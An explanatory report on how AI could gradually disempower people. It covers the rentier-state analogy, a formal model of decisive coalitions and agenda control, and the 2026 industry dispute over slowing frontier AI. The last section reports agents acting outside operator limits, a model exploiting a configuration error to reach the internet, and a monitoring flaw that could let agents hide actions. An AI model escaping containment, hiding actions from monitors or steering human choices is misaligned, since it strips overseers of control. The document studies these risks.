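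These figures cover only workers, but the argument's conclusion is about all of humanity. If the 240 goes to human shareholders, humans still control all 300, though far fewer of them do. For everyone to be disempowered, the owners must lose control too. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to make economic decisions too quickly and on too large a scale for people to oversee, and suggest that some systems may in effect own themselves. They give less support for this step than for the fall in labour's share. Without it, the conclusion would be extreme inequality between people, which is a serious harm but would leave some humans in control.

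### The comparison with oil states

No state has yet run on AI, so Kulveit and colleagues look at states that depend on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states. A government that sells oil can keep taxes low, pay for public services and buy off potential challengers. Kulveit told CBS News that these governments are often authoritarian because their income doesn't depend on taxing ordinary people. He expects something similar if states stop needing their citizens for the economy and the military.

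Much of the evidence on the "resource curse" supports him. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviewed the research and found strong evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. A meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy. The theory concerns where a government's money comes from, which most early studies measured poorly. *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy* uses better revenue data, and Ross reports that it also found a large effect on the survival of autocracies.

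Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached a different conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). When countries are compared with each other, the effects of other differences between them can be wrongly attributed to oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, might have remained a monarchy without it. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed countries over time, with some data going back to 1800. Increases in reliance on natural resources were not associated with authoritarianism, and some of their results suggested a benefit.

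Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed those data and concluded that each side was partly right. Until the 1970s, a handful of international companies kept most of the profits from oil outside the West. Then governments nationalised the industry or negotiated better terms. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil production became democratic at more than twice the rate of the oil producers.

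Oil made governments less dependent on their citizens only once the governments, and not foreign companies, received the money, which complicates the comparison with AI. If a few AI companies keep most of the profits, a government may become weaker instead of more independent, especially if the companies are based abroad. Its citizens could still lose influence, but to the companies.

The evidence is mixed for countries that are already democratic. Ross describes some studies in which oil made democracies more stable, others that found no such benefit, and a few in which it harmed only poor democracies or those with weak institutions. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democratic than those without it. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll find that Guyana's huge oil discovery has not transformed its politics in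 the way the theory predicts. Studies within countries are less reassuring, since all seven that Ross reviews found that windfalls helped elected local officials stay in office.

Brooks and Kurtz write in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development* that researchers are perhaps further from a consensus on the resource curse than they were a decade or more earlier. Smith and Waldner explain in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that this is partly because researchers mean different things by the term. Some ask whether oil makes countries less democratic, others whether it keeps existing autocracies in place, and others whether it stabilises any kind of government. Kulveit and colleagues fear for today's democracies, so they need evidence that oil makes countries less democratic, but the best evidence is that it keeps existing autocracies in place.

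Two field experiments tested the link between taxes and accountability more directly. Ross describes one with 1,863 Indonesian villagers, in which a "taxation" treatment led people to monitor officials more and a "windfall" treatment did not. *The participation dividend of taxation* reports an experiment in a large Congolese city, where the government collected property tax in some of 356 neighbourhoods, chosen at random. Compliance rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. People in the taxed neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to attend town hall meetings or submit evaluations of the government, a 31% increase.

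These experiments show that people demand more of a government that taxes them, but not that the government meets those demands because it needs the money, which is the claim Kulveit and colleagues rely on most. People who lived on payments from AI profits might also watch their government closely, since it would decide their whole income.

The comparison could also understate the danger, because oil states still need human soldiers, police and clerks, and AI might replace them too. On the other hand, many oil-rich autocracies had little experience of democracy when oil revenue began, whereas most Western countries already have established courts, parties and parliaments.

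### Resistance and conflict

People may resist gradual disempowerment. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, an August 2026 paper from the Czech Academy of Sciences, Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies also produce negative feedback, in which a harm provokes a reaction that reduces it. By leaving this out, he argues, they fall into technological determinism, in which technology drives events while people look on.

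The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička thinks the skilled professionals whom AI now threatens may be better placed to organise than earlier workers. He also expects new conflicts between people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and people who have lost work or autonomy because of it.

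Kulveit and colleagues describe disempowerment as global and permanent, but Jedlička expects countries to diverge. The European Union has long protected workers, China's Communist Party tightly controls the economy, and the United States has relied mostly on voluntary rules. A society might also react to advanced AI before it arrives, so a widely believed forecast of disempowerment could help prevent it. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which expectations of a breakthrough become powerful enough to redirect the technology.

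Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would not necessarily notice the problem and coordinate to stop it. Companies that refused to replace people with AI would lose to companies that replaced them. A country that gave up some of AI's economic benefits to protect its citizens' influence could end up weaker than one that didn't. The researchers also expect AI surveillance to help governments stop unrest before it becomes a threat.

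Jedlička's historical examples partly support both sides. People did resist, but he concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. He also accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that the gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before unrest interrupts it.

Resistance has a good chance of working while institutions still depend on people, but a much smaller one once AI does the work and the policing. A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers, and a revolt threatens a government whose soldiers might join it. Mass layoffs would probably provoke an early reaction. People whose incomes were rising while their share of the economy shrank would be harder to organise, so relative disempowerment could be more dangerous.

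Jedlička does not estimate how likely resistance is to succeed, and he presents his mechanisms as a way to widen the range of possible futures. He gives good reasons to doubt a smooth, worldwide loss of human control, but they are weaker reasons to expect that people will keep it.

### Wages, ownership and redistribution

Economists have a standard reply, based on comparative advantage, to the fear that machines will leave people with nothing to do. Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or cook 10 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 10 reports for every meal it cooks, while the person gives up only one. If the number of AI systems is limited, everyone gains when the AI writes the reports and people do the cooking.

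Comparative advantage guarantees that people have something to sell, but not that they can live on what they earn from it. Suppose anyone can rent the AI for $1 an hour, and it cooks ten meals in that time. The labor for each meal then costs 10 cents, so a person who cooks one meal an hour can't earn more than 10 cents an hour unless customers prefer a human cook. Comparative advantage protects wages only while AI is scarce or expensive. It does even less to protect people's influence, because an employer who can replace a worker for 10 cents an hour has little to fear from a strike.

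People could instead live on the profits from AI. In the hypothetical economy above, pension funds and ordinary shareholders could receive much of the 240. Kulveit and colleagues cite a reply by Millidge, who argues that owning capital does not preserve power during rapid growth. English landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But they lost it to other people, and many kept their estates for generations, so the example is better evidence of relative disempowerment than of absolute disempowerment.

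Governments could also share out the gains. *AI and the Economy* (2026) presents the optimistic case, in which AI raises output, tax revenue grows without higher tax rates, and governments can spend more on education, health and courts. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, has stressed the role of taxes in redistribution if AI displaces workers, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed an American Equity Fund to distribute the gains from owning AI capital.

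Norway invests the state's oil revenue for long-term public benefit. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) cites its fund as evidence that a capable state can turn concentrated profits into public assets. But companies can shift profits from AI abroad, so a country may struggle to tax what they earn from AI used there.

These proposals show how a government could pay for redistribution. Kulveit and colleagues ask why it would keep paying once it no longer needed its citizens' taxes or cooperation. A future leader could then cut the payments, or ignore a lost election, at much less risk. Property rights would be vulnerable for the same reason, since they depend on courts and police to enforce them. Kulveit and colleagues cite a warning by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that people might become too weak to preserve their property rights.

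Pensioners are a partial counterexample. Most of them neither work nor serve in the army, and many live largely on state payments, yet politicians in rich democracies court them because they vote. This suggests that formal rights give people some power by themselves. But workers, soldiers and officials also have reason to support pensioners, because they have ageing parents and expect to retire themselves. No country has tested whether voting rights would survive if the state needed hardly anyone's labour or military service.

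### Present evidence and future capabilities

Institutions clearly depend on people today, and the research on oil and taxation moderately supports the claim that this dependence makes governments more responsive. The evidence that competition rewards institutions for replacing people with AI is weaker. The employer that ordered its developers to double their output pressured them to use AI but did not replace them. The employment gap among young workers in jobs exposed to AI could be an early sign of replacement, though remote work may explain part of it.

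The replacement of people by AI in nearly all roles is a forecast. It would require AI systems and robots that do almost every job, including nursing and policing, better or more cheaply than people. Labour's share of US output, one of the main economic indicators Kulveit and colleagues use, had stayed near 60% when they wrote.

"Gradual Disempowerment" includes a simplified model in which wages rise during the early stages of automation, then collapse before automation is complete. If the model is right, a decade of healthy wages would be poor evidence of safety. The argument is also difficult to refute, because both rising and falling wages are compatible with it.

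The claims that losses will spread between institutions and become permanent depend most on future developments. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial but put no probability on it. Andrew Critch, whom they cite, believes there is a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to artificial general intelligence and die out as a result. That is a personal judgement, and the evidence on today's economies and governments is not enough to confirm a figure close to it.

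### Indicators and remedies

Kulveit and colleagues want governments and researchers to track human influence directly. They propose these indicators:

| Area | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital; the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI; the scale of unsupervised spending by AI |
| Culture | The share of popular content made mainly by people; how common and how deep relationships with AI are |
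| State | The complexity of legislation; AI's role in courts, policy and security; how far democratic procedures still influence outcomes |

Most of these measures track how much people delegate, not whether they could take the work back. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge the problem and list how to distinguish helpful AI from harmful displacement as an open research question. Governments could partly test whether people can take the work back by running drills in which an office works without its AI systems for a week. Formal models of collective agency, such as RAND's, offer another approach.

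Kulveit and colleagues suggest limiting AI's influence through mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI ownership of assets, and progressive taxes on AI revenue, which could also subsidise human participation in key sectors. They also suggest strengthening people's influence through faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI outputs that people can understand, better forecasting tools, and AI delegates that would argue for a person's interests. A delegate could help a busy citizen respond to far more public consultations than she has time to read, but it would also be another system that she depends on and can't easily check.

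"Gradual Disempowerment" predicts that limits on AI will serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies have more to gain from evading a rule when it costs them more, and a country that acts alone may fall behind. For the long run, the paper calls for research on "ecosystem alignment", meaning ways to keep a whole society of people and AI systems responsive to human values. It offers no design for this and states that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment.

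Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, made a more modest proposal to CBS News. She wants companies to build "strategic friction" into their processes by requiring a person to take part at fixed steps. This could help staff keep their skills, but it would slow Hammer Co. down while its competitor did not have to slow down. A legal requirement that applied to both companies would remove that disadvantage, at least within one country.

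*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes taxing the units of text that AI models process, and urges governments to pass such laws before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. This is sensible if people's leverage is going to shrink, because they can get more from a government that still needs them. But a later government could repeal the tax. To make that harder, voters could ask for payments from a fund that citizens own directly, or for constitutional protection, though both would still depend on the government obeying the courts.

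## RAND's model of collective human agency

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), the mathematician Alvin Moon and the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux count the groups that have the power to settle a decision and look at who belongs to them. By contrast, most of the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose track how much people delegate to AI. Moon and Boudreaux work at RAND, a US non-profit research organisation.

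The Washington Stand's *When the Machine Decides* (2026), a commentary from a Christian advocacy group, paraphrases RAND's concept of collective human agency as humanity's capacity to make consequential choices about shared resources, institutions and the social environment. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says that AI has increased his own agency, since he can now write apps he never thought he could build. But he worries that millions of reasonable decisions to delegate could add up to a situation in which no human really decides anything.

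### Decisive coalitions

The model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into joint decisions. A decision domain is a set of related decisions, such as those on a town's planning applications. The participants are everyone whose choices count towards the outcome, and a coalition is any group of participants.

A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter by agreeing, whatever the others want. In the usual notation of the field, coalition C is decisive for option x over option y if:

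every member of C prefers x to y ⇒ the group chooses x over y

A decisive coalition is minimal if it would lose this power when any one member left. On a planning committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition. Four members can also settle a vote, but they don't need the fourth. The number of minimal coalitions is the number of ways to pick three people from five:

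5! / (3! × 2!) = 10

Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them, including how many members are human. Power is spread evenly on this committee, since each person belongs to six of the ten minimal coalitions. If the council let the chair decide alone, the only minimal coalition would consist of the chair.

### The end state

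The model has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. In the same standard notation, there is then a group M such that, for every pair of options:

C is decisive ⇔ C contains all of M

The members of M can settle anything if they agree, and nobody can settle anything without them.

The nearest classical result is Arrow's impossibility theorem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. He required a rule to work for any set of individual rankings, respect unanimous preferences, compare two options only by how people rank those two, and never produce a cycle, such as ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A. For any finite group, the only rules that meet all these conditions make one member a dictator. A common proof shows that every decisive coalition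 of two or more people contains a smaller decisive one, then repeats the step until one person remains.

The Kirman–Sondermann theorem, which *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (Eastaugh, 2023) re-examines using mathematical logic, describes the structure behind this. Under Arrow's conditions, the overlap of two decisive coalitions is itself decisive. Majority rule lacks this property. Members 1, 2 and 3 of the planning committee can settle a vote, and so can members 3, 4 and 5, but member 3 can't settle it alone. Majority rule avoids a dictator because it allows the group's preferences to form cycles, and these cycles matter when an AI chooses the options.

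Taken literally, the model's end state of a single minimal decisive coalition does not require AI. A committee of five humans that requires unanimity has only one such coalition, the whole committee, yet few people would say its members had lost their agency. A village ruled by one elder also has only one. Whether a small number of coalitions is alarming therefore depends on who belongs to them, and the case to fear is a single minimal coalition with no humans in it.

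### Removing people and adding AI members

Moon and Boudreaux describe three routes by which AI erodes human agency. Human disenfranchisement reduces the number of people in decision-making roles. AI enfranchisement gives AI systems decision-making power, and AI agenda control lets them shape which options human decision-makers see. Competition between institutions could encourage all three.

The effect of disenfranchisement is the simplest to count. Suppose software takes over part of the committee's work and the council stops filling vacant seats. With three members left, any two can settle a vote, so there are three minimal coalitions. Once only two are left, both must agree, so there is one minimal coalition and the committee has reached the formal end state, even though all its members are human. The US Department of Transportation might be a real case. According to the campaign group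 Revolving Door Project, it is considering whether some AI decisions need no human oversight.

To illustrate enfranchisement, suppose that AI systems replace the committee's five members one at a time and that each AI system has a full vote. The table shows who belongs to each of the ten minimal coalitions.

| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
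| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The first AI member eliminates six of the ten all-human coalitions, but the four remaining humans can still easily outvote it. The third AI member eliminates only the one that is left, but it matters much more because the two remaining humans can no longer pass anything by themselves. If the committee also chooses its own members by majority, the humans can't vote the AI systems out either.

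The total number of minimal coalitions and their size stay the same throughout, so two of the three metrics would show no change. A committee of five AI systems still has ten minimal coalitions, so by the formal definition it hasn't reached the end state. Moon and Boudreaux offer the end state as a reference point for how close a group is to irreversibility, but in this example the humans lose the power to reverse course long before the group reaches it.

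The table also assumes that the AI members decide separately. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that a few companies and models may in effect come to make decisions that millions of people used to make. If the committee's two AI members run on the same model and always vote alike, they need only one human ally, while all three humans must agree to outvote them. This reduces the ten minimal coalitions to four. If three members run on the same model and always vote alike, that model wins every vote, and the committee has in fact reached the end state, even though its rules still describe ten possible majorities.

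Whoever controls that model may then decide the outcome. If one company can change all three votes with an update, power has moved from the committee to the company's staff, who are human. A metric that only distinguishes humans from AI systems could therefore miss a loss of democratic control.

### Choosing the options

Now suppose all five members are human, but an AI system reduces ten possible building sites to a shortlist of three. The committee still has ten minimal coalitions, yet seven sites can't win. If the AI picked the shortlist at random, the site the members liked best would have a 30% chance of being on it.

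An AI that knows the members' preferences can do more. Suppose three councillors must choose a site for a school:

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | North | East | West |
| Ben | East | West | North |
| Cara | West | North | East |

Majority rule produces a cycle here. North beats East by two votes to one, East beats West, and West beats North. If an AI can choose which two sites go to a vote, it can decide the winner even though every councillor votes freely. It can offer North and East for North to win, East and West for East to win, or West and North for West to win.

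The definition of a decisive coalition can cover this if the decision includes the shortlisting. The decision then has six participants, the five committee members and the AI, which does not vote. For a particular site to win, the AI has to shortlist it and three committee members have to vote for it. There are still ten minimal coalitions that can secure a given site, but each now consists of three committee members and the AI. No all-human coalition controls the whole process, but an analyst who looked only at the final vote would miss this because only humans cast votes.

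The committee could regain control by giving any three members the right to add a site to the list. This wouldn't help if the members didn't know the site existed, which is why Boudreaux, in the interview with RAND, calls agenda control the subtlest of the three routes. Publishing all ten sites would help members find out about those left off the list.

Someone always has to narrow down the options, though, and before AI it was probably a council clerk with her own preferences. The philosopher Philipp Koralus expects that people will increasingly need AI agents to help them identify which choices and questions to consider. Five part-time councillors can't look at 10,000 possible sites, and software that finds a good one nobody had thought of gives them more choice. A fair assessment would compare the AI's shortlist with the one the committee would otherwise have received.

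Agenda control may already be occurring in government. The Revolving Door Project says that US agencies use AI tools to categorise public comments on proposed rules. An official who reads only a summary of the categories may never see an unusual objection that the software filed under a broad heading. This effect is possible but undocumented, and staff who sort thousands of comments by hand also overlook some points.

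None of the three routes clearly covers an AI that changes what the members want, as chatbots did in the persuasion experiments. In that case, the outcome would change even though the coalitions and the options stayed the same.

### Whether an adviser is a decider

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a machine-learning system produces risk scores that help staff screen child welfare cases. The staff make the decisions, so the system is not formally part of any decisive coalition. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that such systems in effect exercise delegated authority. A human who is involved only at the end of the process reviews results that someone else's objectives and constraints have already shaped.

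Advisers can also gain power without any change in the rules. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which systems that gave people direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time. When the systems later gave wrong guidance, this reliance made people worse at noticing even obvious errors. An official might start out weighing a recommendation and end up approving it by habit.

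An alternative to counting members is to measure causal influence. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* describes disempowerment as a loss of causal influence over decisions, infrastructure and the future. On this view, the system's influence in Allegheny County depends on how often staff would have decided differently if it had given a different score. Researchers could test this by withholding the score in a random sample of cases, if the county was willing to handle those families' cases without it.

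But if causal influence were the only criterion, too many things would count as deciders. A blood test often determines what a doctor prescribes, yet she hasn't handed her authority to the laboratory. She would question an implausible result and stop using a laboratory that made many mistakes. If officials would do the same with an AI system, it is reasonable to call it an adviser. If they wouldn't notice its mistakes, or would approve its recommendation anyway, the model should count it as a participant.

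### Finding coalitions in a real organisation

An analyst can work out a committee's decisive coalitions from its voting rules, but few decisions in agencies and companies have such clear rules. For example, a manager signs a contract, but the finance department can delay it, and a lawyer's warning may stop it without a vote.

Records of past decisions are limited evidence of how a group makes decisions. A 5–0 vote could occur under majority rule, under a rule requiring unanimity, or under a chair whom everyone else obeys. Contested decisions are more informative because they show who lost, but organisations often settle disagreements in conversations that leave no record.

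Listing the coalitions by observation is also impractical in larger groups. Twenty people who decide by majority have 167,960 minimal decisive coalitions, so an analyst would have to calculate the metrics from an assumed decision rule. Moon and Boudreaux say that their metrics apply to a wide variety of decision-making processes. This is mathematically plausible, but in most organisations the hard part would be establishing who can decide what, and a mistake there would affect every metric.

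### Delegation that people can take back

Suppose the planning committee lets an AI decide small applications, such as those for garden sheds, for a year, but can cancel the arrangement by majority vote. The AI is now the only minimal decisive coalition for small applications, but the committee's ten human coalitions can still determine who decides them. Whether the town has lost any agency depends on which of these domains the analyst counts.

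The committee has lost no agency because it chose to delegate and can stop, like the driver who follows a navigation app. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes how much influence people have at a given time from how likely they are to lose it permanently. Handing over the sheds reduces the committee's present influence but does not necessarily make a permanent loss more likely. The coalition metrics measure present influence, and they help assess the risk of permanent loss only if they also cover decisions about who gets to decide.

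Boudreaux gives RAND three reasons why the end state could be irreversible. AI systems would be in control and would have to choose to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to take it back, and AI would be so deeply embedded that removing it would be costly and complex. Only the first reason follows from the definition of the end state, if "all choices" includes changing the rules and the single coalition consists of AI systems. The other two concern skills and costs, which can't be inferred from the number of coalitions.

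Another model, from *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026), links human capability to delegation through three assumptions: learning requires some existing capability, it requires practice, and people forget what they don't use. Together these can trap people who delegate, because the less they know, the less they gain from practice. A planner who has decided no cases for years gets less from practising again than one who stopped last month. The model, which Park and colleagues calibrated to education, medicine, navigation and aviation, has a critical threshold beyond which dependence becomes irreversible.

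Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, find a tipping point for whole communities. In their model, good decisions need a community's shared general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. People who learn for their own purposes also add to the shared knowledge. Accurate advice from AI agents gives them less reason to learn, so the shared knowledge shrinks. The MIT Stone Center, which published the working paper, explains that moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, but very accurate agentic AI does more harm than good.

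If this is right, each town could keep the legal power to take back its planning decisions while the country ran short of people able to make them. But both results come from models, and people have strong reasons to maintain some skills. For example, an insurer or a court might insist on trained planners even if the committee didn't.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and keep the expertise, institutional knowledge and means of deliberation this would require. This is their most practical recommendation, because a council can make the assessment without knowing anything about coalitions. Every few months, it could have staff decide a sample of shed applications without the AI, then check how long they took and how many of their decisions were overturned on appeal.

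### Minimum human participation

Moon and Boudreaux also want policymakers to consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure. They suggest that organisations such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could treat the composition of coalitions as a measurable part of AI risk.

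The effect of such a requirement would depend on its details. If every majority on the committee of two humans and three AI members had to include at least one human, the three AI systems could no longer decide alone, and the two humans together could block any proposal. But the humans still couldn't pass one without an AI member's vote, including a proposal to remove the AI members. To be able to reverse course, humans would need enough votes to win without any AI member, which requires at least three of this committee's five seats.

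Even three human votes provide little protection if the members approve whatever the software recommends. Spatola makes this point about current US policy, which he thinks risks treating human presence as human judgement.

### Override rates, time and scope

The other two recommendations are to develop evaluations of how AI systems affect human decision-making and to monitor the composition of coalitions over time. In the interview with RAND, Boudreaux suggests simpler warning signs: how often people override an AI's recommendation, how much time and space they have to decide, and whether the AI has authority over one task or many. He puts more emphasis on trends than on single readings.

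Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. The table compares two hypothetical officials who use the same software.

| | Official A | Official B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cases in which the official alone would have disagreed with the AI | 100 | 20 |
| Overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Disagreements in which the AI prevailed | 80 | 0 |

Both have an override rate of 2%, but Official A gave way in four out of five disagreements and Official B never did. To tell them apart, an agency would need to record each official's own judgement before showing the recommendation, at least in a sample of cases. Boudreaux similarly sets out his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

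Decision times have a similar weakness, since an official who takes two minutes instead of ten may be skimming or may have a better summary. It would help to compare her times on cases where the AI turns out to be right with her times on cases where it is wrong. If she approves both equally fast, she probably isn't checking the AI's work.

Scope of authority is the easiest to document. Tsipursky proposes in *A Democracy That Uses AI Agents Needs Permission Receipts* that institutions record what an agent can read and change, whom it can contact, how much it can spend and which actions need a named person's approval. Comparing these records over time would show whether an agent's authority had grown, but not whether the named person had read what they approved.

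As of late 2026, no public body appears to collect all three measures or calculate the coalition metrics. Governments keep inventories of their AI systems, however. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, publishes a table of its own AI uses with their purpose, expected benefits, stage of development and techniques, but the table doesn't cover overrides or decision times. Spatola cites Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana as states building stronger rules through inventories, impact assessments and required human review. The National Taxpayers Union's *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a review of the US Treasury's inventory, calls for human input and review before any enforcement action against a taxpayer, and treats the difference between AI that assists and AI that acts alone as crucial.

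RAND is developing "agency audits" that governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making. Auditing the model alone would have limited value, because the same system can harmlessly advise experienced staff in one office and effectively make the decisions in another where nobody has time to read its reports. Inventories already list many of the places where agencies use AI, so a government could start by adding data on how often officials override the AI and a sample of the judgements they made before seeing its answer.

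## Who sets the pace of frontier AI: the dispute of 2026

In 2026, AI agents at several companies acted outside the limits their operators had set. From July, employees, executives and politicians in the United States argued over how fast the companies should build stronger systems. The companies wanted time to make their systems controllable, while many other people wanted a say in the companies' decisions. The table lists the main steps, who took them and who could have overruled them.

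| Step | Who decided | Who could overrule them | What was enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter "Pacing the Frontier", July | 1,224 employees of AI companies | Their employers and the government, by ignoring it | Nothing |
| OpenAI's training pause, September | OpenAI | OpenAI itself | Nothing |
| Pledge to admit outside evaluators, September | Anthropic, then OpenAI | The same companies | Nothing |
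| White House accord, September | Donald Trump and six executives | Each signatory, for its own company | Nothing |
| California's SB 53, in force since January | State legislature and governor | Congress or a court | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| Bills in Congress | Nobody yet | The president, by veto | Nothing until one becomes law |

### The employees' letter

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI laboratories published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the text.

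The letter was not binding, but its signatories have some power because AI companies need researchers. If a few hundred of them refused to work on a model, they could delay it without any change in the law. By late November, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and some wanted to stop training new ones, according to an Axios article that Ya Libnan reposted as *AI leaders beg* (2026). The letter was about AI taking over more of the research, which would reduce the researchers' leverage.

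### Pauses at the companies' own discretion

Sam Altman said that the July breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and that companies might have to "pace the rate of AI development" while society adapted, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

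Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness they found could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes. The pause probably improved OpenAI's control of its models, but the public gained no new control over the company because OpenAI decided for itself when the repairs were good enough.

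Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one. It adds that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The best outside assurance of the delay therefore comes from securities law, which exists to protect investors.

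### Amodei's plan and antitrust law

On 12 September Amodei proposed that the whole industry slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and the July breach had persuaded him that a more capable swarm of equally misaligned agents could do catastrophic damage. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weaker models of that time. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk.

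Pacing, as he uses the word, doesn't mean halting training. It means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outsiders confirm it. His plan has three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

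Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but the evaluators lack the legal powers that the state gives bank supervisors and have only the access a company grants. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have since given evaluators less than full employee-like access because they want to protect their intellectual property.

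The second step led to a competition lawsuit within a week. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed class of other subscribers. They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions worth less. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Their evidence is largely that the other companies' leaders publicly agreed with Amodei on the day he published his essay. In late October the parties were still arguing over whether SpaceXAI could leave the case for arbitration, according to *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026).

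Antitrust officials have shown little enthusiasm for an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that combining regulation with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that a 2014 policy on cybersecurity gives companies some reassurance about sharing technical warnings, but doesn't settle whether they may coordinate on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Rivals can probably tell one another about a dangerous flaw, but they take a legal risk if they agree to wait until everyone has fixed it. Amodei had anticipated this problem and asked the government to mediate talks between companies, or at least enable them.

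### The White House accord

By 14 September Trump had rejected guardrails for AI, saying the only one needed was a strong, smart president. Two weeks later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended but didn't sign, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

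Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The accord's text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says it "may make sense to codify these steps" later. But as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the signatories set no common test and did not assign a government body to choose auditors. Financial auditors also work for the companies they examine, but under legal standards and with penalties for fraud.

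On 3 December officials and the companies added deadlines. The companies agreed to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have the board committee review compliance by 31 January as well, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The deadlines make the accord easier to judge, because in January anyone can ask each company who its auditor is, though a company without one will face only embarrassment and not a fine.

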